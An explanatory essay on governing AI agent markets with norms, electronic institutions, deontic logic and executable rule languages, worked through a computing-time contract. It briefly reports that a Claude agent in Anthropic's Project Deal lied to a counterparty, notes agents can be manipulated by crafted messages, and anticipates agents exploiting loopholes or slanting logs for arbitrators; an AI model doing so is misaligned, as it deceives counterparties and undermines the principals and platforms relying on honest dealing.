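# Electronic institutions and normative multi-agent systems as governance for agent economies

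## Agent economies, norms and institutions

A normative multi-agent system is a society of software agents with explicit, machine-readable rules and mechanisms for publishing, monitoring, enforcing and changing them. An electronic institution is a software platform that implements such rules. It defines the roles agents can take and the messages they can send, and agents interact through it. Computer scientists have worked on both since the 1990s, with auctions and electronic contracts among the main test cases. For most of that time few AI agents traded anything of value, but more are starting to.

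### Markets where agents already trade

An agent economy is one or more markets in which AI agents offer, negotiate, buy and sell with little human involvement in each deal. Each agent trades on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Most of the newer agents are language-model agents, in which a large language model makes the decisions and acts through software. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect such an economy to emerge by accident unless somebody designs one, and to trade freely with the human economy, so that a crash among agents could also harm people. They cite as a precedent the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse usually attributed to automated trading by programs far simpler than current agents.

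OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened a marketplace for agents in beta on 30 June 2026. Builders list agents with their services and prices, and agents post tasks and pay when they get the result. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), payments for standardised services settle instantly with each call, while payments for complex work go into escrow, where software holds the money until the work is done. Each agent keeps a single identity across all its jobs and builds its reputation under that identity.

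A larger and messier example is x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent requests a paid resource, such as a data feed, and the server replies with a price. The agent resends the request with a signed authorisation to pay, and an intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain. No person approves the purchase. Grigera Naón reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026) that Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, had counted more than 138 million such payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% of them were for less than 10 cents. Developers were giving agents budgets for computing power, live data and code tools.

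That count is a poor measure of trade. Faking volume is cheap because the facilitator pays the transaction fees. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% were between linked wallets, such as wallets with the same original funder. These might be fake trades or a custodian's internal bookkeeping. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to services they could name, though independent trade could have totalled up to about $20 million.

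A real purchase may also come from a scheduled script, which leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain company TRM Labs, first removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers from the x402 total on three blockchains. Of the $25.6 million that remained, between 0.6% and 7.5% looked like the work of agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The method counts an agent that repeatedly buys one service at one price as a script, so it may miss some agents. Even so, agent trade on this protocol is real but tiny, and most of the hundreds of millions of payments cited for it are not agent trade.

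A smaller market provides better evidence that agents can bargain. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell personal belongings for 69 of its employees, each with a $100 budget. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, negotiating in ordinary English without going back to the employees for approval. The employees then met and handed over the goods.

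### Why the operator cannot count on good agents

Markets like these are open multi-agent systems, which independently built agents may enter and leave. *Modeling Agent Institutions*, by Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, lists four features of such systems: nobody knows in advance which agents will take part or when, the operator does not know what the agents want, the operator has no say in how they decide, and the agents may break the rules.

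The OKX market fits the description well. Developers can connect agents built with outside tools such as OpenClaw and Claude Code without a standard OKX account (Ramesh, *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, 2026). OKX can see the messages that such an agent sends, but it normally cannot see the instructions behind them or tell whether the principal will switch to a different model tomorrow. x402 is even more open, because anyone who can write a script can use it.

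Project Deal gives reason to doubt that competition or good engineering will fill such markets with well-behaved agents. Its market was closed and friendly, since Anthropic supplied every model and wrote every agent's instructions, and the principals were colleagues. Even so, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he owned, and another falsely told a counterparty that it had been busy moving into a new home. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got on average $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and a principal who cannot tell that an agent is performing badly has little reason to replace it.

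Bădică, Bădică and colleagues explain in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) that the classic agents of older multi-agent research ran on beliefs, goals and plans written by a programmer, whereas a language model's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights that nobody can simply read. This difference affects the most basic step in governance, telling agents the rules. A rule that a programmer added to a classic agent's knowledge base stayed there. A language model can use a rule from its prompt during that session, but its weights do not change, and the next session starts without the rule. An operator may therefore publish a rulebook to every agent in the market and still not know which of them will act on it.

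Tomašev and colleagues add that language models make things up and tend to flatter, and that an adversary can manipulate them with crafted input. Manipulation is a particular problem in a market, where each agent has to read messages from parties with an interest in misleading it. A decent agent with an honest principal may therefore break a rule because a rival's agent tricked it. Better models should reduce such accidents, but they will not solve the operator's problem, because the operator does not choose the models, and a highly capable agent whose principal wants to cheat is a bigger problem than one that makes mistakes.

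### Norms and institutions

If the operator cannot govern what agents think, it has to govern what they do, and it does this with norms. A norm is a rule about what an agent must do (an obligation), must not do (a prohibition) or may do (a permission), often under a condition and with a deadline. Unlike an ordinary line of program code, a norm is something an agent can break. Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre and Harko Verhagen take this point from the computer scientists John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa in their introduction to AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005). Meyer and Wieringa complained in 1993 that software designers usually just ruled illegal behaviour out of their specifications, and so had no way to state what should happen when it occurred anyway.

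The same introduction draws on sociology to distinguish between reasons for following a norm. Some people comply to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, some to keep their standing in a group, and some for the norm's own sake. A developer may well try to train the third motive into a model, but the operator of an open market cannot verify that this worked for any given agent, so it has to rely mainly on the first two.

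An institution, in the sense used by economists such as Douglass North and Elinor Ostrom, is a set of conventions, and an organisation is the body that puts them into practice. According to Fornara and colleagues, the institution concerns what can be done and the organisation concerns who does it. For example, OKX is an organisation, while the rule that money for complex work stays in escrow until delivery is part of an institution, and another company could adopt it. The two are easy to confuse in software because people tend to use one name for the rules, the running system and the firm behind it. The distinction matters in a market because the firm has interests of its own.

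Institutions also create facts. A buyer's acceptance of an offer is an institutional fact, which holds only because a rule makes a certain message count as an acceptance. The arrival of that message's bytes at a server is a brute fact, which holds without such a rule. Philosophers call a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C" a constitutive rule. A market needs many constitutive rules before it can apply any obligation. For example, it can't apply an obligation to pay on acceptance until a rule defines what counts as acceptance.

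In 1992 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" for artificial agents, modeled on traffic rules, which restrict everyone a little so that they collide less and can still get where they are going. Their approach suited a designer who could build the law into every agent. Electronic institutions came later in the decade, when researchers in Barcelona turned the procedures of a Spanish fish auction into software (the Fishmarket project) and put the rules in the platform instead of the participants. Logicians had been studying obligation and permission since 1951, in a field called deontic logic, and by 2004 their main computer-science workshop had taken multi-agent systems as its theme. The two lines of work came together in April 2005 at the first symposium on normative multi-agent systems, in Hatfield, England.

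### Blocking a violation or punishing it

There are two ways to make a norm effective. Regimentation makes violations impossible because the platform blocks the forbidden action. Enforcement leaves violations possible but detects and sanctions them. The introduction to the AISB proceedings gives an example from public transport, where a metro gate stops anyone without a ticket, while a train passenger can board without one but may then meet an inspector.

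A sanction is a consequence attached to a violation. Fornara and colleagues distinguish material sanctions, such as an immediate fine, from social ones, such as damage to a reputation. Social sanctions last longer but work only if other agents can find out about the reputation and use it.

Fornara and colleagues name electronic markets as a setting that may call for regimentation throughout. The x402 data suggest that some market rules can't be regimented. A platform could easily block sham trades in which a wallet pays itself, but it could block those between two wallets with the same owner only if it knew who owned them. Hodge points out that x402 does not record who is responsible for a payment, and that most agents' owners have not used the voluntary registries where they could declare it. The platform would therefore still need inspectors to enforce a ban on sham trades between wallets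 with the same owner.

### A deal for computing time

Suppose a seller agent promises a buyer agent 100 hours of computing on a named chip by noon, and the buyer agrees to pay $500 on delivery. If the hours come late, the seller owes the buyer $50 in compensation. Agents already buy computing power, so this deal is only a little larger and more formal than existing ones.

The deal contains three norms. The seller agent has an obligation with a deadline, and the buyer agent has an obligation that starts only on delivery. The $50 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises because somebody has violated another obligation. Any system governing the deal has to perform a series of functions, and a failure in one tends to disrupt the later ones.

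Someone must first state the rule in a form that the two agents and the platform all interpret the same way. A single chip needs more than four days to run for 100 hours, so "100 hours by noon" cannot mean that one chip will have finished the work by then. The natural reading is that the buyer agent has working access to the hours by noon, and the deal needs a constitutive rule to that effect. The terms also need a time zone for noon, and they don't specify whether the buyer agent still owes the full $500 if delivery is late. Human contract law fills such gaps with default rules, which apply unless the parties agreed otherwise, and Fornara and colleagues describe an electronic institution, ANTE, that does the same. Language-model agents that bargain in free text, as in Project Deal, will probably leave more of these gaps than agents with a fixed menu of messages.

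Next, the platform must establish what happened. Delivery takes place on the seller's machines, so the platform has no record of it unless someone reports it. In ANTE, certain agents have the institutional power to make such reports, and an event becomes an institutional fact when one of them announces it. If the seller agent reports access at 11:58 and the buyer agent reports no access until 12:10, the platform needs a basis for accepting one report over the other.

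The platform must then block violations or detect them, and this deal requires both. It can regiment the payment by taking the $500 into escrow before the deal starts, which ensures that the money is available. It cannot similarly stop the seller agent from being late. For that norm it needs a monitor, which compares events with the rules and decides whether an agent has fulfilled or violated them.

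A violation leads to a sanction. In this example, the seller agent owes $50, and the platform might add a fine or a suspension. A $50 penalty alone won't deter the seller agent if a second buyer offers $60 extra to be served first, because the agent gains $10 by making the first buyer wait. Raising the penalty to $500 would remove that incentive, but it would also make every promise riskier for honest sellers whose machines sometimes fail, and some of them would stop offering deadlines or leave the market. ANTE addresses this trade-off with adaptive sanctions, which are designed to deter violations without discouraging agents from entering contracts.

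The last function is revision. Fornara and colleagues expect self-interested agents to look for outcomes to which a contract attaches no consequences. This contract is easy to exploit because a seller agent could hand over working access at 11:59 and let the machine drop out at 12:05. Under the letter of the rule, it delivered on time and may collect its $500. Someone then needs the authority to amend the definition of delivery and to decide whether the amendment covers existing deals.

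## How logic represents obligations and violations

The $50 clause in the computing deal applies only after the seller agent has broken another clause. Such clauses are called contrary-to-duty obligations, and much of the work in deontic logic has gone into them. They are difficult to formalise, and a program that reasons from a badly formalised contract can go wrong just when somebody breaks the contract and the parties most need a correct answer.

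### Obligation as truth in ideal worlds

Most introductions start with standard deontic logic, which adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic. O(p) reads "it is obligatory that p". An act is forbidden if O(¬p) holds, where ¬ means "not", and permitted if O(¬p) does not hold. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out, the system takes over ordinary logic and adds two axioms and a rule:

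- K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, then so is its "then" part.
- D: O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Obligations never conflict.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, then so is O(p).

The meaning of O comes from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some worlds are acceptable relative to the actual world, meaning that everything obligatory in the actual world happens in them. O(p) is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and p is permitted if it holds in at least one. The logic also requires at least one acceptable world. This makes D valid, because if p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to hold in that world, which is impossible.

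In the computing deal, the buyer agent has its access by noon in every acceptable world. The actual world may not be one of them, so O(p) does not imply p. By contrast, whatever is necessarily true is true. Ernst Mally presented the first formal system of deontic logic in 1926, but it missed this difference. Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari (2026) report in *Mally's Deontic Logic* that in his system an act is obligatory if and only if it happens, a result that almost all later logicians have rejected. A logic with this result cannot represent a seller violating its obligation by providing access late.

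In the 1950s Alan Ross Anderson defined obligation in a way that is closer to how a platform works. He defined O(p) as □(¬p → s), where □ means "necessarily" and s originally stood for something like liability to a sanction. Under this definition, the seller agent ought to deliver because failing to deliver necessarily makes it liable. Obligation is tied to liability, not to actual punishment, so a violation that nobody detects is still a violation. Being liable may just mean that somebody is permitted to punish you, so the Stanford entry questions whether the definition explains obligation or already assumes it, though the formal results don't depend on the answer.

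### Chisholm's paradox in the computing deal

Roderick Chisholm published the best-known problem for this logic in 1963, using the example of a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. The same problem arises in the computing deal if the platform also has rules about invoices. Let d mean that the seller delivers and i mean that it sends an invoice.

1. The seller ought to deliver: O(d).
2. It ought to be that if the seller delivers, it invoices: O(d → i).
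3. If the seller does not deliver, it ought not to invoice: ¬d → O(¬i).
4. The seller does not deliver: ¬d.

Nothing is strange about these four sentences, and many real contracts contain something like the first three. But the logic produces a contradiction from them:

5. O(d) → O(i), from line 2 and axiom K.
6. O(i), from lines 1 and 5.
7. O(¬i), from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O(¬i), from line 6 and axiom D.

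Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a platform that reasoned from these rules could derive that the buyer owes $1 million.

Rewriting line 2 or line 3 removes the contradiction, but the rewritten rule then follows from another line and adds nothing. If line 3 becomes O(¬d → ¬i), it follows from line 1. The seller delivers in every acceptable world, so any conditional that begins "if it does not deliver" is trivially true there, including "if it does not deliver, it invoices". If line 2 becomes d → O(i), it follows from line 4, since a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. Giving up axiom D is no better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that in logics of this family a single pair of conflicting obligations makes every act both obligatory and forbidden.

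The $50 clause has a milder version of the problem. The formulas O(d), ¬d → O(pay) and ¬d don't contradict each other, but in this logic they imply O(d ∧ pay), where ∧ means "and". So the seller ought both to deliver by noon and to pay compensation for not delivering by noon. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. A buyer agent that took this conclusion literally would demand both the delivery and the compensation.

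### Ranking the worlds

One popular repair represents conditional obligation with a single two-place operator, O(q|p), read "given p, it ought to be that q", instead of combining an ordinary "if" with an ordinary O. Bengt Hansson's 1969 semantics ranks worlds from better to worse and makes O(q|p) true if q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds.

We can rank the possible worlds for the computing deal from best to worst: delivery with an invoice, delivery without an invoice, neither, and an invoice without delivery. The best worlds overall contain delivery, the best worlds with delivery contain an invoice, and the best worlds without delivery contain no invoice. All three rules hold, and they are consistent with the seller's failure to deliver.

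The drawback appears when the platform has to determine what the seller should do now. The best worlds overall still contain an invoice, so the unconditional obligation to invoice stands. The logic does not allow us to infer that the seller ought not to invoice from "given no delivery, no invoice" and the fact of no delivery. Allowing this inference, which logicians call factual detachment, would bring back the conflict, because the logic already allows deontic detachment (from O(d) and O(i|d) to O(i)). The Stanford entry questions the point of a conditional obligation that never yields an actual one.

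Many defenders of factual detachment answer that it is safe once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. This works for contracts with deadlines. If delivery is due by noon, the seller can still deliver on time at 11:00, so it ought to deliver and invoice. If it has not delivered by noon, timely delivery is no longer possible, and it ought not to invoice. If the seller promised only to deliver "soon", the contract sets no time at which failure becomes settled.

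José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a logic with separate operators for ideal and actual obligations, in which an agent's decision can settle the facts that determine its actual obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes obligations too easy to escape. A seller agent that decided at 11:00 not to deliver would have an actual obligation to pay $50 and only an ideal one to deliver, even though it had an hour left to change its mind. This objection seems right for a market, where a platform should treat non-delivery as settled only once the deadline passes, whatever the seller plans.

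### Norms as pairs

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre started from a different complaint, that standard deontic logic treats norms as true or false sentences. A norm can be in force or not, and agents can obey it or break it, but it makes no sense to call it true or false. Input/output logic instead represents a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that given a, it ought to be that x. The logic takes facts as input and produces obligations as output. *What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2003) explains it for newcomers.

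The simplest version of input/output logic starts with the facts and all their logical consequences. For every norm (a, x) whose condition a is among them, it collects the obligation x, and then it adds the logical consequences of the obligations it has collected. A stronger version also treats these obligations as if they were facts, so that one norm can trigger another.

*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) works through Chisholm's example. In terms of the computing deal, the norms are (⊤, d), (d, i) and (¬d, ¬i), where ⊤ is always true, and the input is ¬d. The version with feedback again yields a contradiction, because the obligation to deliver triggers the obligation to invoice. The repair is to keep as many norms as possible while the output stays consistent with the facts. This removes (⊤, d), whose output contradicts ¬d, and keeps the other two, so the output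 is ¬i (do not invoice). *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) traces the reason for this filter to Hansson, who took the input as settled. What has happened cannot be undone, so an obligation that conflicts with it can no longer guide anyone.

That is the right advice for the seller agent, but it is not enough for the platform. The output omits the duty to deliver, although Steen notes that this duty is in principle still in force. A platform that relied only on this output would tell the seller not to invoice and would have no record that the seller had done anything wrong. The platform therefore needs a second check that compares each applicable norm with the facts before the filter removes any norms.

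A more worrying problem is that the result depends on the wording of the norms. Makinson and van der Torre raise this doubt themselves, with the example of a holiday cottage. One norm says that the cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, and another that if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. If there is a dog, the filter removes the first norm, and the owner must put up a fence and a sign. Splitting the first norm into "no fence" and "no dog" seems to change nothing, but the filter then removes only "no dog". "No fence" remains and conflicts with the norm that requires a fence, which leaves two equally large sets of norms to choose between. A cautious reasoner, which accepts only what both sets support, concludes that the owner need not put up either a fence or a sign. In an agent market, two programs could therefore reach different conclusions about what a party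 owes because one translated a paragraph of English into one norm and the other translated it into two.

The filter also makes the computation harder. Checking whether something is obligatory is already coNP-complete without the filter, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst cases, and adding the filter moves the problem one level up the polynomial hierarchy. This hardly matters for a contract with three clauses, but it could for a large code such as DAPRECO, a knowledge base that encodes much of the EU's data protection regulation in a variant of input/output logic. Steen's program, *rio*, uses fast solvers for propositional logic. It generates a finite summary of everything obligatory in a situation, so an agent doesn't have to guess possible obligations and check them one by one.

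### Putting the compensation inside the norm

Of the three repairs, the one that fits the $50 clause most directly is the work of Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo. In *Logic of Violations* (2006), Governatori and Rotolo introduce an operator, ⊗, that joins an obligation to its remedy. A ⊗ B means that A is obligatory and that, if A fails, B is obligatory and makes up for the failure. The clause becomes:

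contract ⊢ deliver by noon ⊗ pay $50

The condition is on the left of the ⊢ sign, and on the right is a list ordered from best to worst. If the seller delivers by noon, the situation is ideal. If the seller is late and pays the $50, the situation is sub-ideal but acceptable. If the seller is late and does not pay, the situation is non-ideal and the seller is in breach.

Contracts often put a duty in one clause and its remedy in another, and the logic has a rule for joining them. It derives the single norm above from "under the contract, deliver by noon" and "under the contract, if not delivered by noon, pay $50". If the clauses stayed separate, the first would have no remedy, and a late seller that had paid the $50 would still count as in breach.

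Chisholm's example also comes out consistent. The duty to deliver and the duty not to invoice after a failure combine into deliver ⊗ not invoice, and the rule about invoicing after delivery does not apply because nothing was delivered. Awkwardly, though, a seller that delivers nothing and sends no invoice lands in the acceptable, sub-ideal class, as if withholding the invoice compensated for the missing hours. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, accepts that some norms have the form of a compensation without legally compensating for anything. The logical form alone doesn't show which duties are remedies and which only limit the damage, so somebody has to mark them.

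Remedies can fail too. If the seller does not pay the $50, the contract might require $80, which extends the list. Under the recursive definition in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014), a violation counts as compensated if the violator has violated none of the obligations in the remedy, or has compensated for those it did violate. A seller that misses the $50 but pays the $80 has therefore made full amends for the late delivery. The paper also gives a stricter definition, under which the $80 makes up only for the missed payment. Either definition is workable, but the parties need to know which one they have agreed to.

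Governatori and Rotolo also combined ⊗ with defeasible logic, in which a rule supports its conclusion unless something stronger opposes it. Contracts need this to handle exceptions. If a declared power failure excuses late delivery, the exception overrides the duty, and the seller owes nothing. In a violation, the duty remains in force and the seller has broken it. Daniel Bonevac's 1998 repair used defeasible reasoning for the paradox itself, and an objection in the Internet Encyclopedia is that it treats a violated obligation as a defeated one. The distinction matters in a market because a seller with a valid excuse should keep its reputation, while one that is late without an excuse perhaps should not. The ⊗ operator keeps the two cases separate, since paying the remedy never cancels the original duty.

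In *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, Governatori and Rotolo allow two obligations to combine into one only if neither depends on the violation of the other. The obligation to deliver therefore cannot be combined with the obligation to pay for not delivering.

The 2006 system's simplicity limits what it can express. It cannot directly state a choice of remedies, such as a refund or a replacement, and its inventors were unsure what it would mean to deny that B compensates for A. Lang later proved in *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (2020) that a substantial fragment of this family of logics translates into classical modal logic, the older and better understood logic of necessity and possibility.

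A more important limit for markets is that ⊗ ranks outcomes without measuring the distance between them. Once they have paid $50, a seller whose machine broke down and a seller that sold the same hours to someone else for $60 more are in the same sub-ideal state. Governatori and Rotolo describe such a norm, from the addressee's side, as a choice between doing x and facing the sanction, and self-interested software will probably treat it that way.

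### Deadlines and duties that outlive them

"Deliver by noon" has so far been a single symbol with no time inside it. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) sorts obligations by how they behave over time. A punctual obligation holds at one moment, and a persistent one over an interval. Persistent obligations divide further:

- An achievement obligation requires something to happen at least once in the interval. "Give the buyer access by noon" is one.
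- A maintenance obligation requires something to hold at every moment of the interval. "Keep the machine available until the buyer has used its 100 hours" is one.

The computing deal has a loophole because an achievement obligation ends as soon as the seller meets it, so the seller violates nothing when the machine becomes unavailable at 12:05. To close the loophole, the buyer also needs a maintenance obligation that starts when the achievement obligation ends.

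A monitor can report the breach of a maintenance obligation at the first failure, but can confirm compliance only at the end of the interval. With an achievement obligation, it can confirm compliance as soon as the obligation is met, but must wait for the deadline to report a breach. Without a deadline it could never report one, which is why the $50 needs its own due date.

Achievement obligations differ in two more ways that a contract should settle. Some are preemptive, meaning that an agent can fulfil them before they come into force. If the buyer's duty to pay begins on delivery and the buyer pays an hour early, most people would say that it has paid, but a program that checks only for payments after delivery would require a second one. Some are perdurant, meaning that they remain in force after being violated. If the duty to deliver is perdurant, the late seller owes both the hours and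 the $50; otherwise it owes only the $50. A buyer training a model over the next week would presumably want the hours as well as the money, while a buyer that needed the chip for a noon deadline would want only money, but more than $50.

### Can temporal logic judge compliance?

Linear temporal logic is a well-tested language for statements about time, and engineers have mature tools for checking systems against its formulas. A formula in this logic describes a run, which is a sequence of states. Gp means that p holds now and always afterwards, Fp that p holds now or at some later point, and p U q that p holds until q does. If n means that noon has come and d that the seller delivers, then ¬n U d states that the seller delivers by noon. It would be convenient to write every norm this way and to call an agent compliant if its run makes all the formulas true.

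Governatori argued in 2014 that this can misjudge compliance when violations have remedies. His example is an invented privacy act based on the structure of Australian law. The first section forbids collecting personal information without a court order. The second excuses illegal collection if the collector destroys the information before looking at it. The third forbids anyone from collecting medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

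Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it makes amends for collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal, and nothing excuses that. Governatori presented this case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed. A market could easily have similar rules. An exchange might forbid unlicensed selling, accept a late fee as a remedy, and let only agents with permission to sell offer credit. An unlicensed agent that sells, offers credit and then pays the fee has still broken the rule on credit.

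Let C stand for the court order, A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it and D for collecting medical information. Governatori used G for prohibitions and F for permissions, because in deontic logic permission is the absence of a prohibition, and Fp is likewise the absence of G¬p. The act then becomes four formulas:

- ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B): without an order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it. Here ⊗ has a temporal definition, in which B must follow the violation.
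- C → FA: with an order, collecting it is permitted.
- G¬A → G¬D: if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information.
- FA → FD: if the first is permitted, so is the second.

The company's run makes all four formulas true. The first holds because the destruction follows the collection, and the second because there is no court order. The third holds because the company collected personal information, which makes G¬A false. The fourth holds because it also collected medical information. The test therefore passes a company that is clearly in breach. The formulas do not distinguish what happened from what was permitted, so the company escapes the second prohibition by breaking the first.

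Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that only the translation is at fault. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen", so nobody should use F for it. They sort the possible runs directly:

- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)), where ∨ means "or". At every point there is either an order or no collection of any kind.
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D). Somebody collected personal information illegally, destruction followed each time, and nobody collected medical information without an order.
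- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))). At some point without an order, somebody collected medical information, or collected personal information and never destroyed it.

Every run falls into exactly one class, and the company's run correctly falls into the third. Temporal logic can therefore express which runs comply with the act. Governatori had already conceded this, writing that the example defeats one formalisation and not the logic itself. The remaining objection was that somebody first has to work out by hand which runs break the law, and the formulas only record the answer.

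That objection is still reasonable, because the act makes the rule on medical information depend on a permission that the formulas of Alechina and colleagues leave out. A person noticed that only a court order can grant this permission and wrote ¬C → ¬D. If the legislature later also allowed collection with the subject's consent, someone would have to find and rewrite every formula that relied on this reasoning, whereas a logic with explicit permissions would need only one new rule. For a market whose rules change, it is probably sensible to keep the rulebook in a deontic language and generate temporal formulas from it for the monitor.

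### Which contract terms fit the logics

These logics represent conditions, deadlines, exceptions and fixed remedies well. A careful drafter could write the whole computing deal with ⊗, defeasible rules and the types of obligation above, and software could then determine from an agreed set of facts who is in breach. None of these logics is best at everything, but for deals of this size their differences matter less than whether both agents use the same logic.

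The logics are weaker at representing who owes what to whom. O(d) states that delivery ought to happen, without naming a seller or a buyer. The usual extension adds an operator for "the seller brings it about that" and represents the seller's duty as "it ought to be that the seller brings it about". John Horty found a flaw in combining this reading with ideal worlds. Suppose an agent holding $5 can keep it or gamble, and might win another $5 or lose what it has. The best worlds are those in which it gambles and wins, so under this reading it ought to gamble, which is plainly bad advice. Duties that pass between parties are harder still to represent. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) identifies a contrary-to-duty obligation in the Act that involves several agents and arises when a notified body, an organisation that assesses AI systems, fails in its duties. Another such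 obligation depends on a requirement "no longer" being met, so the logic must also handle time.

The logic represents quantities poorly. If the seller provides 97 of the 100 hours, d (the proposition that the seller provides all 100) is false, just as it would be if the seller had provided nothing. A drafter can add arithmetic outside the logic or write a separate obligation for each hour, but must anticipate partial delivery.

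Standard deontic logic also handles silence poorly. If the contract does not mention reselling the hours, reselling is permitted, because whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Makinson and van der Torre distinguish this negative permission from positive permission, which a code grants explicitly or which follows from what it grants. The difference matters to a buyer agent planning to resell, because the absence of a prohibition does not protect it if the platform later adds one.

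Logic handles vague standards worst. Suppose the seller must make reasonable efforts to restore access after an outage. A logic can represent "makes reasonable efforts" by a symbol, r, and correctly derive that the seller owes compensation if r is false. But it can't determine whether two reboots in 40 minutes make r true. The drafter can replace r with a time limit that a monitor can check, say 15 minutes. That limit would put a seller in breach for taking 20 minutes to repair a difficult fault, yet allow a seller to ignore a trivial one for 14 minutes. Alternatively, the contract can give an arbitrator the power to declare that efforts were reasonable, and the logic can derive the consequences from that declaration. A language model could arbitrate cheaply, since it can read the clause and the repair logs together, but each party would then have a reason to write its logs to get a favorable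 ruling.

Good faith is harder than reasonableness to replace with a number. It is partly meant to catch conduct that follows the letter of a contract but defeats its purpose, including tricks the drafter never imagined. A maintenance obligation closes the 12:05 loophole only because somebody has already thought of it, and the seller agent can still look for others.

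## Rule languages that software can execute

A logic can determine who is in breach once all the facts are in, but a platform receives its facts one event at a time. After each event, it has to determine which duties have started, which have ended and what to do next. Languages for running norms therefore give each norm a state that changes with events.

### The life cycle of a norm

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, present NPL(s), a programming language for norms and sanctions. Each norm has an activation condition. When the condition becomes true, the interpreter creates an obligation with four parts: the agent that owes it, a condition that must stay true for the obligation to continue, the goal and the deadline. The delivery clause of the computing deal could look like this:

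```
norm deliver: signed(deal)
  -> obligation(seller, not cancelled(deal), access(buyer,100), noon)
  if unfulfilled: late .

sanction-rule late: not power_failure(seller)
  -> sanction(seller, pay(50)) .
```

The obligation is then pending (NPL(s) labels this state "active") until one of three things happens. If the buyer gets access before noon, the seller has fulfilled the obligation. If noon comes first, the seller has violated it. If the agents cancel the deal first, the obligation expires and nobody is at fault. The table shows these three cases, assuming a late delivery still earns the $500.

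| Event | Duty to deliver by noon | Duty to pay $500 | Duty to pay $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All histories: agents sign at 9:00 | activated, now pending | not activated | not activated |
| On time: platform accepts a report of access at 11:58 | fulfilled | activated, now pending | not activated |
| Late: noon passes with no accepted report | violated | not activated | activated, now pending |
| Late: platform accepts a report of access at 12:10 | still violated | activated, now pending | pending |
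| Late: seller pays $50 at 12:30 | still violated | pending | fulfilled |
| Cancelled: both agents withdraw at 10:30 | expired | not activated | not activated |

In NPL(s), violation is a final state for an obligation. The rules in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) likewise end an obligation when its deadline passes. Under the code above, a seller who misses the deadline therefore no longer owes the hours. To keep the duty in force after the deadline, somebody has to write a second norm that the violation activates.

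The sanction has a similar gap, because the rule only records that the seller should pay $50. Another norm has to make someone collect the money. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an agent called bob has two seconds to apply a fine. If bob misses the deadline, a further sanction calls for removing bob from the system. Something has to carry out that removal too, so the chain needs to end in an action that the platform performs automatically.

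### Production rules

A production rule has the form "if these facts hold, add or delete those facts". García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2006), in *Norm-Oriented Programming of Electronic Institutions*, designed a language of such rules as a "machine language" for norms, into which designers could translate higher-level languages. García-Camino (2010), in *Normative Regulation of Open Multi-agent Systems*, gives a fuller version. The platform keeps a list of facts, including each agent's credit, the messages it has tried to send, and its current obligations, permissions and prohibitions (together, its normative position). Agents add their attempts to the list, the interpreter applies every rule whose conditions hold, and the agents then act on the updated list. The central rule, slightly simplified, is:

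att(E) & per(E) & not(prh(E)) → add(inst(E))

One rule turns an attempted event into an institutional event if a permission covers it and no prohibition does. Another deletes an obligation to pay once the agent has paid. A third fines an agent €20 for missing a deadline and records the sanction so that the interpreter doesn't charge the agent again for the same deadline at the next step.

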